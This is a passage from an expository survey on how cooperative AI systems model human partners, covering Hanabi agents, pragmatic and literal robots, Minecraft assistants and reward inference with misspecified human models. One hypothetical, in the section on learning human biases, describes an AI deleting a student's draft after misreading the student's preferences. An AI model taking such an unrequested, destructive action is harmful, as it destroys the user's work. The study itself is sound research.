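Training all the levels at the same time helps because each level's partner keeps changing. The levels act almost at random early in training and become more predictable later, so each one practises in a wider range of situations, much as Fictitious Co-Play agents do with half-trained partners in Overcooked. A changing partner's actions are also harder to interpret, so the learner relies more on the literal meaning of hints. Cui and colleagues checked this by training networks to guess a player's hidden cards from games with level-1 agents. The cross-entropy, which is higher when guesses are worse, was 1.58 for games with the fully trained agent and 1.70 for games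 with versions saved throughout its training.

To test the agents with a human-like partner, the researchers trained a model to imitate human players, using 208,974 games from the website Board Game Arena. The table gives each method's average scores with this model and with agents from other runs of the same method. It includes off-belief learning, a related method from Hu and colleagues.

| Training method | With agents from other runs | With the human clone |
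|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Level-k, one level at a time (level 5) | 17.17 | 13.03 |
| Cognitive hierarchy, all levels together (level 5) | 21.42 | 14.59 |
| Level-k, all levels together (level 5) | 22.14 | 15.86 |
| Off-belief learning (level 4) | 23.76 | 16.00 |
| Best response to the whole level-k hierarchy | 23.29 | 16.59 |

The cognitive hierarchy did worse than level-k when each method trained all its levels together, although it assumes more realistic beliefs about other players. Cui and colleagues think this is because its agents practised mostly with low-level partners. They drew the partners' levels from a Poisson distribution with a mean of 2 and left out level 0, so most of the level-5 agent's partners were at levels 1 and 2. Two level-1 agents score only about 4 points together. Practising with this mixture also made hints less reliable and gave the agent less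 reason to hint.

The agent in the last row also practised with a mixture of levels, but about three quarters of its partners came from levels 4 and 5. The cognitive hierarchy's problem was therefore probably the weight it gave to weak players, not the mixing. A distribution of levels that describes a human population well may be poor for training.

The order of the last two rows is uncertain because Hu and colleagues report a score of 16.76 for off-belief learning with the clone, which would put it slightly ahead of the best response to the hierarchy.

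### A ladder that separates the past from the future

Level-k has a weakness in cooperative games. A level-1 agent assumes that its partner acted at random in the past, which keeps the agent from reading arbitrary meanings into the partner's hints. But it also assumes that the partner will act at random in the future, so it has little reason to tell the partner anything.

Off-belief learning keeps the first assumption and drops the second. It starts from a policy π₀, usually random, and trains a new policy π₁. To value an action, the agent works out which hidden cards would be likely if π₀ had chosen every past action, and then assumes that everyone will follow π₁ from now on:

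V(a) = average over the hidden cards, given π₀ in the past, of the total reward from a, given π₁ in the future

π₁(a) ∝ exp(V(a) / T)

The second line is the logit formula, with 1/T in place of β. The noise does not represent human error here. Hu and colleagues proved that if T is above zero and players take turns, each π₀ leads to exactly one π₁. Separately trained agents should therefore, in theory, end up playing the same way. Level 2 repeats the procedure with π₁ in place of π₀, and so on.

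A small game shows the difference from a cognitive hierarchy. Alice can see whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can signal with a light bulb, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the pet, or end the game for 1 point. Bob can also decline to guess, which earns 0.5 points.

Self-play agents use the light to tell Bob which animal it is, but half of them use "on" for cat and half for dog, so two agents trained separately gain 10 points if their signals match and lose 10 if they don't. The level-1 agent in a cognitive hierarchy expects Bob to choose at random regardless of what he sees, so it takes the guaranteed 1 point. In the experiment, higher levels of the hierarchy went straight to arbitrary light signals. The level-1 agent in off-belief learning expects Bob to use what he sees,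 so it removes the barrier to show him the animal. The pair then earns 5 points, even if the two agents were trained separately.

In Hanabi, two level-1 agents trained this way average 20.92 points, compared with about 4 for level 1 in the level-k hierarchy. A pair can therefore get most of the points without any conventions. Paired with the human clone, agents averaged 13.56 points at level 1, 16.03 at level 2 and 16.76 at level 4, so most of the gain came from level 2, the first step beyond literal reading.

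Reasoning at a higher level can also lower scores when the partner reasons at a lower one. When Fukushima and Puphal paired agents from different levels, a level-5 agent averaged 19.33 points with a level-1 partner, while two level-1 agents averaged 21.09. The level-5 agent treated its partner's colour hints as signals to play a card. When it played a card immediately after such a hint, the play failed 13.3% of the time, compared with about 1% when its partner was also at level 5. Level 2 seems a safer choice when the partner's level is unknown, since it averaged 21.37 with level 1 and about 23 with level 5.

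### Good partners and good predictors

The clone from Board Game Arena gives only a rough idea of how these agents would do with people. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) cloned players from 101,096 two-player games on another website, hanab.live. When these clones played with copies of themselves, they lost all their lives in 11 to 18% of games.

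The researchers then improved the clones through self-play, with a penalty for departing from the original clone's choices. This cut the share of lost games to 0.1% or less. The improved proxies still predicted a person's next move correctly 63% of the time, 3 to 8 percentage points less often than the clones.

These proxies are the test partners in a public benchmark called AH2AC2. Entrants receive only 1,858 of the two-player games and play 1,000 games with the proxies over the internet, so they can't train on the test partners. A second test measures how well an agent predicts human moves. A player has 20 possible moves (5 plays, 5 discards and 10 hints), so an uninformed guess would have a cross-entropy of about 3. The initial two-player leaderboard from June 2025 included these results:

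| Method | Average score with the proxies | Cross-entropy on human moves |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.04 | 1.33 |
| Best response to a clone | 19.41 | 10.82 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 14.01 | 3.52 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 7.81 |
| Clone improved by self-play | 12.76 | 0.96 |
| Self-play | 10.16 | 12.60 |
| Clone | 2.12 | 0.86 |

The plain clone predicted people best but was the worst partner. The best response to a clone was the second-best partner, but it predicted people far worse than an uninformed guess, presumably because it gave almost no probability to moves it would not make. So a high score with human-like partners is not evidence that an agent's method of reasoning describes people. Off-belief learning did fairly well on both tests, but a clone trained on fewer than 2,000 games predicted people better than it did.

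Off-belief learning also won only because human data was scarce. When Dizdarević and colleagues trained a clone on the entire dataset, the best response to it averaged 22.59 with the proxies, close to the 22.76 that the proxies average with each other. This test favoured the best response, since the clone and the proxies came from the same recordings, but it suggests that levels of reasoning are most useful when a designer has few recordings.

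The language model DeepSeek-R1 averaged 5.43 points with the proxies, or 9.91 when its instructions described the conventions that players on the website use. It played only 100 games in each case. In the three-player version, which had no off-belief learning agent, it came first with 14.62 points. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) found that the best language models tested, playing with copies of themselves, reached the lower quartile of human scores. Both tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

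### Measuring what people read into a hint

To find out whether people resemble any of these levels, researchers need to compare people's play as well as their scores. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) proposes a measure that compares how often plays fail with how often they would be expected to fail if players took every hint literally.

For each card someone plays, the researchers list every card it could be, given the hints and the cards in view. In their example, hints have shown that the card is red or blue and is not a 1. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack 3, so only a red 2 or a blue 4 would fit. Among the cards the player can't see, eight match the hints: one red 2, two blue 4s and five that don't fit. The literal chance of failure is 5/8, or 62.5%. The convention gap averages this over many plays:

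convention gap = average literal chance of failure − actual failure rate

Fukushima and colleagues proved that the gap averages zero over many games if the shuffle is fair, players use only what they have seen and been told, and the partner's choices reveal nothing beyond their literal content. A positive gap therefore suggests that the choices revealed more than that. It does not prove that the players share a convention, because a partner who tends to point out playable cards also produces a positive gap.

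In 425 games between people on hanab.live, the literal chance of failure averaged 31.4%, but only 5.3% of plays failed, a gap of 26.2 percentage points. The gap for off-belief learning agents rose from 1.6 points at level 1 to 12.4 at level 2 and 21.7 at level 5. The gap does not measure skill, since these people had a larger gap than the level 5 agents but scored lower, averaging 18.5 points a game compared with about 24.

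The researchers also analysed games between people and AIs from a 2017 study by Eger and colleagues. An AI called Intentional chose each hint by considering what it wanted the person to do next, while one called Outer chose hints that were informative. Both AIs almost never played a card that could fail, so they differed mainly in their hints. The cards people played had a similar literal chance of failure with each AI (38% with Intentional and 41% with Outer), but the actual failure rate was 17.6% with Intentional and 34.4% with Outer. Teams with Intentional averaged 12.1 points and teams with Outer 2.9, so a single step of reasoning about how the partner will take a hint greatly improved results with real people.

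### How many steps do people take?

The gap was larger for people than for level 5, but that doesn't necessarily mean people reason more than five steps deep. Fukushima and Puphal tested this by sorting plays into 21 types of situation, based on what the partner had just done and what the player knew about the card. In the situations where people and agents seem to share conventions, people's gaps differed from level 1's by an average of 15.9 points and from level 2's by 4.1. Level 5's gaps were 2.4 points closer to people's than level 2's were, but that improvement was within the margin of error.

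This comparison left out 11 types of situation in which the gap was larger for people than for agents at any level, which necessarily made people look more like the agents. When the researchers included them, higher levels did come slightly closer to people. But no level came close to people in situations where a hint about one card leads the player to play another.

Players call it a finesse when a hint about one card leads you to play another. For example, suppose every stack has reached 1 and your partner points to a 3 in your hand, which you can't play yet. If hints mean "play", this one makes sense only if you already hold the missing 2. By convention, the 2 is in an agreed position, so you play the card there without having been told anything about it.

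When people played a card that no hint had pointed to, right after a colour hint about another card, the literal chance of failure was 69.6%, but only 5.7% of these plays failed. Across all plays that followed a colour hint about another card, the gap between the literal chance of failure and the actual failure rate was 61.3 percentage points for people and 13.7 for level 5. After number hints about another card, the gap was 41.1 points for people and 10.3 for level 5.

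Such plays make up only 4% of human plays, and level 5 hardly ever makes them, but they account for nearly half of the difference between people's total gap and level 5's. Their frequency multiplied by their gap comes to 2.2 points of people's total gap and less than 0.1 points of level 5's. Fukushima and Puphal suggest that off-belief learning may be unable to produce a finesse, because each level interprets a hint as if the level below had given it, and the lowest level gives hints at random.

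They also tried to estimate people's depth of reasoning by fitting a cognitive hierarchy of the five levels to the human results. The average depth τ reached 8, the highest value they allowed, in all 2,000 resamplings of the data. In 16 of the 20 situations used for the fit, people's gap was larger than every level's, so no mixture of levels could match it, and the estimate does not mean that people reason eight steps deep. Adding a fixed bonus of 14.3 points in those situations fitted the data much better than any value of τ.

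The estimate from the remaining four situations was 4.3 steps, compared with the one to three typical of laboratory games. It rests on very little data, and the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance. The levels of off-belief learning also differ from those of a cognitive hierarchy, as the game with the pet showed.

These results are consistent with the laboratory estimates, which concern people reasoning about an unfamiliar game. The agents did their step-by-step reasoning during training and don't repeat it during play. The people in these games may not reason that way during play either, because the hanab.live community publishes and teaches a system of conventions it has worked out over years. Even pairs who had played together only once, and who had appeared in at most two of the recorded games, had a gap of 22.1 points. They could coordinate as strangers because they had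 learned the same system. Most Hanabi players haven't learned it, so neither the 26.2-point gap nor the AH2AC2 scores should be taken as typical of people in general.

Proxies may also fail to learn these conventions. Fukushima and Puphal trained a clone on 1,700 of the AH2AC2 games and had it play with a level-5 agent. The clone learned to play a card immediately after a colour hint about it, with a gap of 59.9 points. But when a colour hint was about a different card, the clone's gap was −5.7, compared with 61.3 for people. The official proxies were trained on far more games and may have learned the finesse, but the researchers did not test them. If the proxies haven't learned it, an AI that hasn't either could score well on the benchmark and still confuse the people the proxies are meant to represent.

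If people start from conventions they already know, a random level 0 may be the wrong starting point. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) builds a hierarchy in which each level-0 agent follows one fixed convention. Each level-1 agent can adapt to some but not all of these conventions, and the level-2 agent learns to work with both kinds of partner. It tries the most valuable convention first and defers to the partner if the partner doesn't follow it.

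They tested it in a game where two players have to meet at one of several landmarks, some worth more than others. With partners that could adapt, it earned 89% of the best achievable score, compared with 81% for a version of Cui and colleagues' best response to a hierarchy. The test included no human partners, and the game is far simpler than Hanabi.

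## Which human model produces the best assistant when the goal is hidden?

Hanabi players give hints on purpose, but in an assistance game, where only the person knows the goal, anything the person does may hint at it, intentionally or not. A designer therefore has to decide whether the human model should include people who try to show the assistant what they want. The designer also has to decide whether to build the model from a theory of choice, recordings of human behavior, or both.

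### People who act and people who show

A literal person pursues the goal as if they were alone. A pedagogic person chooses actions partly to show the assistant what the goal is. A literal assistant assumes the person is literal, while a pragmatic assistant assumes the person is pedagogic and so infers more from their actions.

These four form a hierarchy like the one in level-k. The literal person is at the bottom, and the literal assistant, the pedagogic person and the pragmatic assistant each respond to the one below. In most laboratory versions of level-k, the person at the bottom chooses at random, but the literal person pursues the goal competently, except that they ignore the assistant.

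*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* gives an example in which a person and a robot are building one of two four-block shapes and have already stacked two blocks. The wide shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, and the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. The person places the third block and the robot places the fourth.

A literal person who wants the wide shape always puts their block at the side. One who wants the tall shape puts it at the side half the time and on top half the time, because the order makes no difference. Suppose the robot starts with a 25% belief in the wide shape and sees a block at the side. A literal robot's belief in the wide shape becomes:

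(0.25 × 1) / (0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 40%

The tall shape is still more likely, so the robot puts the last block on top. If the person puts their block on top instead, the robot is certain that they want the tall shape and completes it. The robot therefore builds the tall shape whatever the person does, and this happens whenever its initial belief in the wide shape is below one third. Assuming a more rational person would not help, because the calculation already assumes that people never make mistakes.

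A pedagogic person who wants the tall shape puts the block on top, where nobody could misread it. A pragmatic robot expects this, so it takes a block at the side as a sign of the wide shape. If people want the wide shape 25% of the time, the pairs build the right shape this often:

| | Literal person | Pedagogic person |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 75% | 75% |
| Pragmatic robot | 62.5% | 100% |

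The pragmatic robot does badly with literal people because half of those who want the tall shape put their block at the side, and the robot then builds the wide one.

In this example, a person who wants the tall shape has a reason to put their block on top only because the literal robot makes errors. If it never made any, it would build the tall shape after either action. If it instead responds quantally with a β of 1, and each block scores +1 if it is correct and −1 if it is wrong, it misplaces the last block 40% of the time after a block at the side, but only 12% of the time after a block on top, when it has no doubt about the goal.

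The person also has to be sensitive enough to this difference to act on it. If the pragmatic robot assumes people have a β of 1, a block at the side raises its belief in the wide shape only to 40%, no higher than the literal robot's. If it assumes a β of 3, the belief rises to 67%.

Sometimes the person needs to be pedagogic but the robot can stay literal. In the paperclip game from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a pedagogic person makes one paperclip and one staple whenever θ, the value of a paperclip, is between about 0.45 and 0.55, so that the robot will make 50 of each. A literal person makes one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5. A literal robot already responds correctly to one of each, so a pragmatic robot would do no better.

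In a simulated navigation task, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also varied how rational the robot assumed its teacher to be. The robot did best when it assumed a moderate amount of noise in the teacher's choices. A robot that assumes random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration, and one that assumes perfect rationality has trouble distinguishing between the many goals that would produce the same path.

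*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) combined the ladder with Boltzmann noise in a simulated kitchen. It solved for a point where the person's way of showing and the robot's way of interpreting fit each other, instead of stopping after a fixed number of steps. In one scene, the person wants soup but the robot expects salad. The person waits instead of chopping spinach. A pragmatic robot concludes that they want soup, because someone who wanted salad would have used that turn to chop the spinach. A literal robot fails to work out the recipe from the same pause.

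With four possible recipes and people at a β of 5, the pragmatic robot and pedagogic person cooked the right meal 97% of the time, compared with 46% for a literal pair. At a β of 2.5 the figures were 70% and 38%, and at a β of 1 they were only 29% and 24%. People who choose almost at random can't convey much, however carefully the robot interprets their actions. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) extended the comparison to larger cooking problems, and teaching again emerged from solving the game without being an explicit aim. But the simulated people in these studies always behaved as the robot's model predicted.

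### Which mistake costs more?

A designer who doesn't know whether people will be literal or pedagogic can make two mistakes. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, proved that one of them always leads to a result at least as bad as the other. In any game where both parties get the same payoff, the pairs rank as follows, from best to worst, though some may tie:

1. pragmatic robot with pedagogic person
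2. literal robot with pedagogic person
3. literal robot with literal person
4. pragmatic robot with literal person

The proof takes three steps. The first pair does at least as well as the second because the pragmatic robot is the best response to a pedagogic person. The second does at least as well as the third because a pedagogic person adapts to the literal robot, and the proof assumes that adapting does not make the result worse. The third does at least as well as the fourth because the literal robot is the best response to a literal person. The block example fits this ranking, with 100%, 75%, 75% and 62.5% for the four pairs in order.

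Whether the literal robot is the better choice still depends on how people behave. In the block example, the pragmatic robot gains 25 percentage points with pedagogic people and loses 12.5 with literal ones, so it does better on average if more than a third of people are pedagogic.

Milli and Dragan tested this with recordings of 60 people from an earlier experiment by Mark Ho and colleagues. Each person moved through a grid towards a goal worth 10 points, crossing tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty, which made eight possible reward functions. Some people earned money only for their own points. The others heard that they would also earn money for the points of another person, who would watch their path, learn from it and then cross a different grid. The second group often visited several safe colours or looped over safe tiles to show the learner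 which colours were safe.

The researchers gave the paths to a literal robot and a pragmatic robot, which had to infer which colours were safe. As the theory predicts, the pragmatic robot with literal people did significantly worse than the literal robot with people who were teaching. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the pragmatic robot with people who were teaching, the group the pragmatic robot was designed for, though that difference was not statistically significant.

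One reason may be that many people who try to teach don't do it the way the model assumes. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of people who were not teaching, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70% of those who were. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with this 70% share, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's barely changed. The pragmatic robot would still have been more accurate than the literal robot, so real people must also have departed from the model in other ways.

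A model that mixed literal and pedagogic behaviour predicted the teachers' actions much better, but giving it to the pragmatic robot did not improve the robot's inferences. Milli and Dragan constructed a small example in which the model that predicts actions better is worse for inferring goals. One goal is twice as common in the data as the other, but the robot assumes that both are equally likely. The other model's errors happen to compensate for this wrong assumption.

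The experiment used single demonstrations, so the robot never acted while the person could still respond. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* defends pragmatic robots because they give people more control, even when the human model is inaccurate. In the block example, a person cannot make the literal robot build the wide shape. The pragmatic robot will build either shape, so a literal person who got the wrong one could learn to put their block on top next time. No one has yet tested this argument with real people.

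Language models appear to make the pragmatic assumption by default. In *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026), three models followed incomplete instructions from a literal speaker, so the interpretation that the context suggested was often wrong. Even when feedback indicated that this interpretation was probably wrong, Claude chose it 92.4% of the time, GPT 79% and Gemini 70%. Some people also keep choosing it and only become less confident.

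### Eight models of a Minecraft builder

The Minecraft task is much larger than these examples, with over 10^400 possible houses and more than 20,000 possible actions, though most actions are unavailable at any given moment. Laidlaw and colleagues built eight human models for it. Two were based on the reward alone, three were clones, and three combined a clone with planning.

Both reward-based models learned to build houses alone. One used PPO, a standard method of learning by trial and reward, with a bonus for varied behaviour so that the model approximates noisy rationality. The other used AlphaZero, which looks ahead through possible sequences of actions.

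The clones were trained on 18 recordings of five people. In half of the recordings the person built alone, and in the other half an experienced player helped without seeing the blueprint. The researchers trained one clone on each half and one on all the recordings. The clone trained on all of them predicted people best in both situations. For people building alone, its cross-entropy was 1.89, compared with 2.11 for the clone trained only on such people, so having twice the data helped more than matching the situation.

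As in Overcooked, people's next action depended on what they had been doing as well as on the state of the world. The best clone's cross-entropy rose to 2.13 without memory and to 2.40 without a record of the person's previous action.

The table compares the two reward-based models with the clone and the hybrid (piKL) that used all the recordings. The cross-entropy column is for people building alone, and the other columns show how much of the house each model completed by itself.

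| Human model | Cross-entropy | After 5 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Clone | 1.89 | 17% | 41% | 71% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 44% | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 80% | 95% |

With natural logarithms, a cross-entropy of 1.89 means the clone gave a typical human action a probability of about 15%, while PPO gave it about 5 in a million. The reward-based models also built far too fast, while the clone built too slowly, probably because its small errors accumulated.

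None of the eight human models chooses actions in order to teach the assistant. The reward-based models learned to build alone, and the hybrids plan as if the other player will do nothing, so both count as literal people on the ladder. If the clones or hybrids teach at all, they could only have learned it from the recordings in which someone was helping.

### Planning that starts from a habit

The hybrid method comes from Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*. They wanted programs that played as well as experts but still played like people. A clone of expert players tends to be weaker than the experts, and a program trained by self-play often makes moves that people find strange. piKL looks for the policy π that maximises

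(expected reward) − λ × (distance of π from τ)

where τ is the clone's policy. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average over π's actions of log π(a) − log τ(a). A large λ keeps the player close to the clone, and a small one lets the player pursue reward.

At the best compromise, moving a little probability from one action to another must gain nothing. This means that Q(a) − λ·log(π(a)/τ(a)) has to be the same for every action, where Q(a) is the value of action a. Rearranging gives:

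π(a) ∝ τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ)

This is Evans and Prokopenko's formula for a person who faces a penalty for departing from a habit, with β = 1/λ and the habit learned from recordings. Jacob and colleagues point out that if all players in a game choose this way with a uniform habit, one that favours no action, the result is a quantal response equilibrium.

Suppose a builder can keep walking or place a block, and placing the block is worth 1 point more. With β = 2 and a uniform habit, quantal response predicts an 88% chance that the builder places the block. If the habit instead comes from a clone that has learned that people in this situation keep walking 80% of the time, the chance falls to 65%.

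For the Minecraft builder, Laidlaw and colleagues used the version of piKL that Jacob and colleagues had developed for chess and Go. It runs many short simulations of what might happen next, at first mostly trying actions that the clone considers likely and then increasingly those that turn out well. An action's probability depends on how many simulations tried it. This approximately solves the same problem with the distance measured in the other direction, from τ to π, which leads to a different formula:

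π(a) = λ × τ(a) / (α − Q(a))

α is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. For small errors, the Minecraft model is close to quantal response, and the builder in the example again places the block 65% of the time. But it makes large errors much more likely. If habit gives two actions equal probability and one is worth 10 points less, quantal response at a β of 2 gives the worse action a probability of about 2 in a billion, while the Minecraft model gives it 2.4%.

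In chess, adding planning to a clone of players rated 1900 to 1999 raised the share of their moves it predicted correctly from 53.2% to 54.3%. In Go, adding planning to a clone of professional players raised that share from 57.8% to 58.5%. In a version of the board game Diplomacy without conversation, a piKL program predicted people's moves as well as the clone did and scored 1.4 times as much as the clone.

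Planning did not improve prediction in Minecraft. Laidlaw and colleagues tried three weights for the clone, and all three gave a slightly higher cross-entropy than the clone alone. They chose the middle weight partly because the model then built at about the same speed as people, so the close match in the table is not independent evidence that the model is right.

### From a human model to an assistant

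Finding a good response to a human model was difficult in itself. Laidlaw and colleagues first trained assistants with PPO, using a clone as the person. Early in training, nearly every block the assistant placed was wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. The best of many variants built only about 7% of the house.

The alternative, AssistanceZero, separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. From everything that has happened so far, a neural network predicts which type of block belongs at each location in the finished house and what the person will do next. The assistant uses these predictions to simulate possible futures before it acts. With the same clone, this assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the number of blocks the person placed or broke from 200 to 158.

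The researchers then trained one assistant with each of the eight human models and tested every assistant with all eight. The assistants trained with piKL models did best overall, and those trained with PPO and AlphaZero models did worst. One likely reason is that PPO and AlphaZero models build almost perfectly, so assistants trained with them get little practice with mistakes and hesitation. When a real person misplaces a block, such an assistant may take the block as reliable evidence about the plan.

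In this comparison, however, six of the eight test partners used clones made from the same 18 recordings. Assistants trained with the PPO and AlphaZero models therefore faced mostly unfamiliar kinds of partner, which probably exaggerated their disadvantage. The comparison also used simulated people, and in Overcooked, tests with simulated people sometimes ranked AIs differently from tests with real people.

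Laidlaw and colleagues tested the assistant trained with the piKL model in the table with 16 people. After a practice round, each person built the same house four times: alone, with this assistant, with an assistant trained by imitation, and with an expert human player who could not see the blueprint. The order varied, and participants were not told which helper they had.

The imitation-trained assistant first learned to predict the actions of a simulated builder without seeing the blueprint, then learned to copy the expert from the recordings. Companies begin training language-model assistants in a similar way. On a scale of 1 to 5, people rated the helpfulness of the imitation-trained assistant at 1.7, the AssistanceZero assistant at 3.1, and the human expert at 4.0. The AssistanceZero assistant also significantly reduced the number of blocks people had to place or break, compared with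 building alone. Participants were impressed that it learned from corrections.

The study shows that an assistant trained with a hybrid human model can help real people, including people whose play was not in the recordings. Whether the hybrid was necessary is still unknown, because no one in the study played with an assistant trained on a plain clone or a reward-based model.

Five people are also a very small sample of everyone who might build a house, and four of them already knew Minecraft. Good cross-entropy scores on this group are therefore weak evidence that the model would predict a beginner well. For chat assistants, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest using a language model to simulate the person. Suh and colleagues describe this as already the usual practice.

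### Was the test fair to noisy rationality?

Laidlaw and colleagues conclude that their results show the problem with modelling people as rational or Boltzmann-rational. The PPO results are stronger evidence against the rational model than against the Boltzmann-rational one, because the human model may have been far too close to perfectly rational.

The appendix lists a single weight, 0.03, for PPO's bonus for varied behaviour and reports no attempt to fit it to people. This weight plays roughly the role of 1/β, which would make β about 33. A correct block earns 1 point, and at that β a person would almost never choose an action worth 1 point less than the best. The researchers did tune piKL by comparing its three settings with real people's behaviour.

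The cross-entropy is further evidence that the noise was set too low. A model that gave each of 20,000 actions the same probability would score about 9.9, and one that ruled out impossible actions would do better still. PPO scored 12.23, which is worse. Setting β to 0 would have improved its predictions, so its score isn't the best that noisy rationality can achieve. AlphaZero's model had a different handicap. The researchers penalised it for doing nothing, to make it explore, but people playing Overcooked stood still more often than they did anything else.

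A fitted β would have predicted people better, but it might not have matched the clone. One β can't represent a person's habits, which is also why noisy rationality predicted people poorly in Overcooked. A fairer test would run piKL with the same planning but a uniform habit in place of the clone, and fit λ to the recordings. Comparing that model with the hybrid would show how much of the hybrid's success came from learning people's habits and how much from a better choice of noise.

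## What does an AI learn about a person's goals if its model of the person is wrong?

If an assistant's model of a person predicts their actions poorly, the assistant can also be wrong about what the person wants. Reward inference means working out a person's goal from their behaviour. It uses Bayes' rule to turn the model's probabilities of actions given a goal into probabilities of goals given the observed actions. If people don't act as the model assumes, the AI can infer the wrong goal, and watching them for longer may only make it more confident.

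### One habit counted four times

Suppose a person takes route A to work every day out of habit, though route B would be better for them by one unit. An AI considers two hypotheses, "B is better by one" and "A is better by one", and starts out treating them as equally likely. It assumes that the person is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. A person for whom A is better would then take it with probability e/(e + 1), or 73%, and a person for whom B is better would take A only 27% of the time. Each trip by route A therefore multiplies the odds of the wrong hypothesis by 73/27, which is e, or about 2.7. After four days the AI's belief that A is better is:

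e⁴ / (e⁴ + 1) = 54.6 / 55.6 = 98%

The AI has treated one habit as four independent pieces of evidence. If it treated the four trips as one choice that the person then repeated, as noisy rationality over whole policies does, it would still favour the wrong route, but with a probability of only e/(e + 1), or 73%. It would then have more reason to ask. The probability would also stay at 73% however many days the AI watched, while under the standard model it would reach 99.995% after ten. Lowering β only delays the problem. With β = 0.5, the AI takes eight days instead of four to become 98% sure.

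*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes late. An AI that models the student as noisily rational can't tell whether they underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. An AI that knew how often people underestimate such tasks could tell. But assuming the wrong bias can be just as misleading. If the AI assumes the student cares too much about short-term pleasure, it may conclude that they enjoy writing through the night, and delete the draft so they can do it again.

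### Mistakes that reveal what people want

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) measures how much an AI loses by misunderstanding people's errors and how much it gains by understanding them. The researchers used simulated people because they couldn't check the AI's answer against a real person's true reward function. An optimal planner values an action by adding its immediate reward to the discounted value of what follows. To simulate different errors, the researchers changed one part of this calculation at a time. For example, one simulated person looked only a few steps ahead, another was too optimistic about chance events, and a third overestimated their control over such events.

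The simulated people first acted in 20 small random worlds, each with 10 states and two actions. The AI watched up to 30 steps and tried to infer which of 64 possible reward functions the person had. When it knew the type and strength of the person's bias, it often learned more from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one. Every type of bias had this effect at some strengths, except one that distorts the size of gains and losses. Many extreme biases made the person's reward function harder to infer.

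A driving simulation shows why a person's bias can help an AI learn their goals. A driver with one of four possible reward functions had to merge into traffic. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between the same two cars whatever their reward. Drivers who planned only three or five steps ahead did the same unless they cared a lot about speed, in which case they went off the road to overtake. An AI that learned nothing would have had a log loss of 1.386, the natural logarithm of 4. The AI's log loss was 1.383 with the drivers who planned seven steps ahead, 0.824 with those who planned five, and 0.690 with those who planned three.

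An AI can learn about a person's goal from their behaviour only if people with different goals behave differently. A perfectly rational person always picks the better of two options, whether it is slightly better or much better. A Boltzmann-rational person picks the better option more often when the difference is larger, so their choices also reveal how much better it is. Chan and colleagues proved that in some problems an AI can learn everything about the reward from Boltzmann-rational behaviour but nothing from rational behaviour.

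A person's bias helps the AI infer their goals only if its model of them includes that bias. When the AI assumed that every biased person was Boltzmann-rational with a β of 10, its inferences could be worse than its beliefs before it observed any behavior. In one grid, a short-sighted person takes a small reward nearby because they never notice a larger one further away. The AI infers that the nearby reward is worth almost as much as the distant one.

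The fixed β of 10 probably explains part of this result. At β = 0 the AI ignores what it sees and keeps its initial beliefs, so the best value of β could not have done worse on average than no inference at all. The experiment measured the harm from being confident in a wrong model, which is greater than the harm from using noisy rationality cautiously.

In many cases, an AI that knew the type of a person's bias but misjudged its strength still learned the person's goals better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. So did an AI that confused two kinds of short-sightedness, a limited planning horizon and steep discounting of later rewards. However, the experiment gave each simulated person only one bias, and real people have several at once.

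### Options the person never considered

An AI can be wrong about what a person was choosing between, as well as about their errors or whether they are trying to teach it. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because they don't notice a cheaper packet with more peanuts. An AI that thinks the shopper compared the two will conclude that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. If it knew that they had noticed only one packet, it would learn nothing from the purchase, because a person with one option takes it whatever they prefer.

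The mistake enters through the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, which sums over all the options the AI thinks the person had. Freedman and colleagues tested its effects in four grid worlds with patches of lava. A simulated person showed the AI the best route they knew of, and the AI had to infer how they felt about lava and long journeys. The table shows the average regret over 24 cases of each type. Regret is the reward the AI lost by being wrong about the person's options, so a negative number means the mistake happened to help.

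| Who knew of the best route | Routes the AI thought the person had considered | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Both | only some of the real ones | 0.04 |
| Both | all the real ones and others | −0.04 |
| Both | some of the real ones and others | −0.001 |
| Only the AI | all the real ones and others | 0.23 |
| Only the AI | some of the real ones and others | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so the mistake usually made no difference to what the AI did. The last row has the highest average regret because it is the only one in which the person's choice can be the worst of all the routes the AI considers. If a person has only bad routes and picks the least bad, but the AI thinks they turned down several better ones, it may conclude that they like lava and long journeys. One case with a regret of 24.7 accounts for half of the last row's average of 2.06, so that average is a very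 rough estimate.

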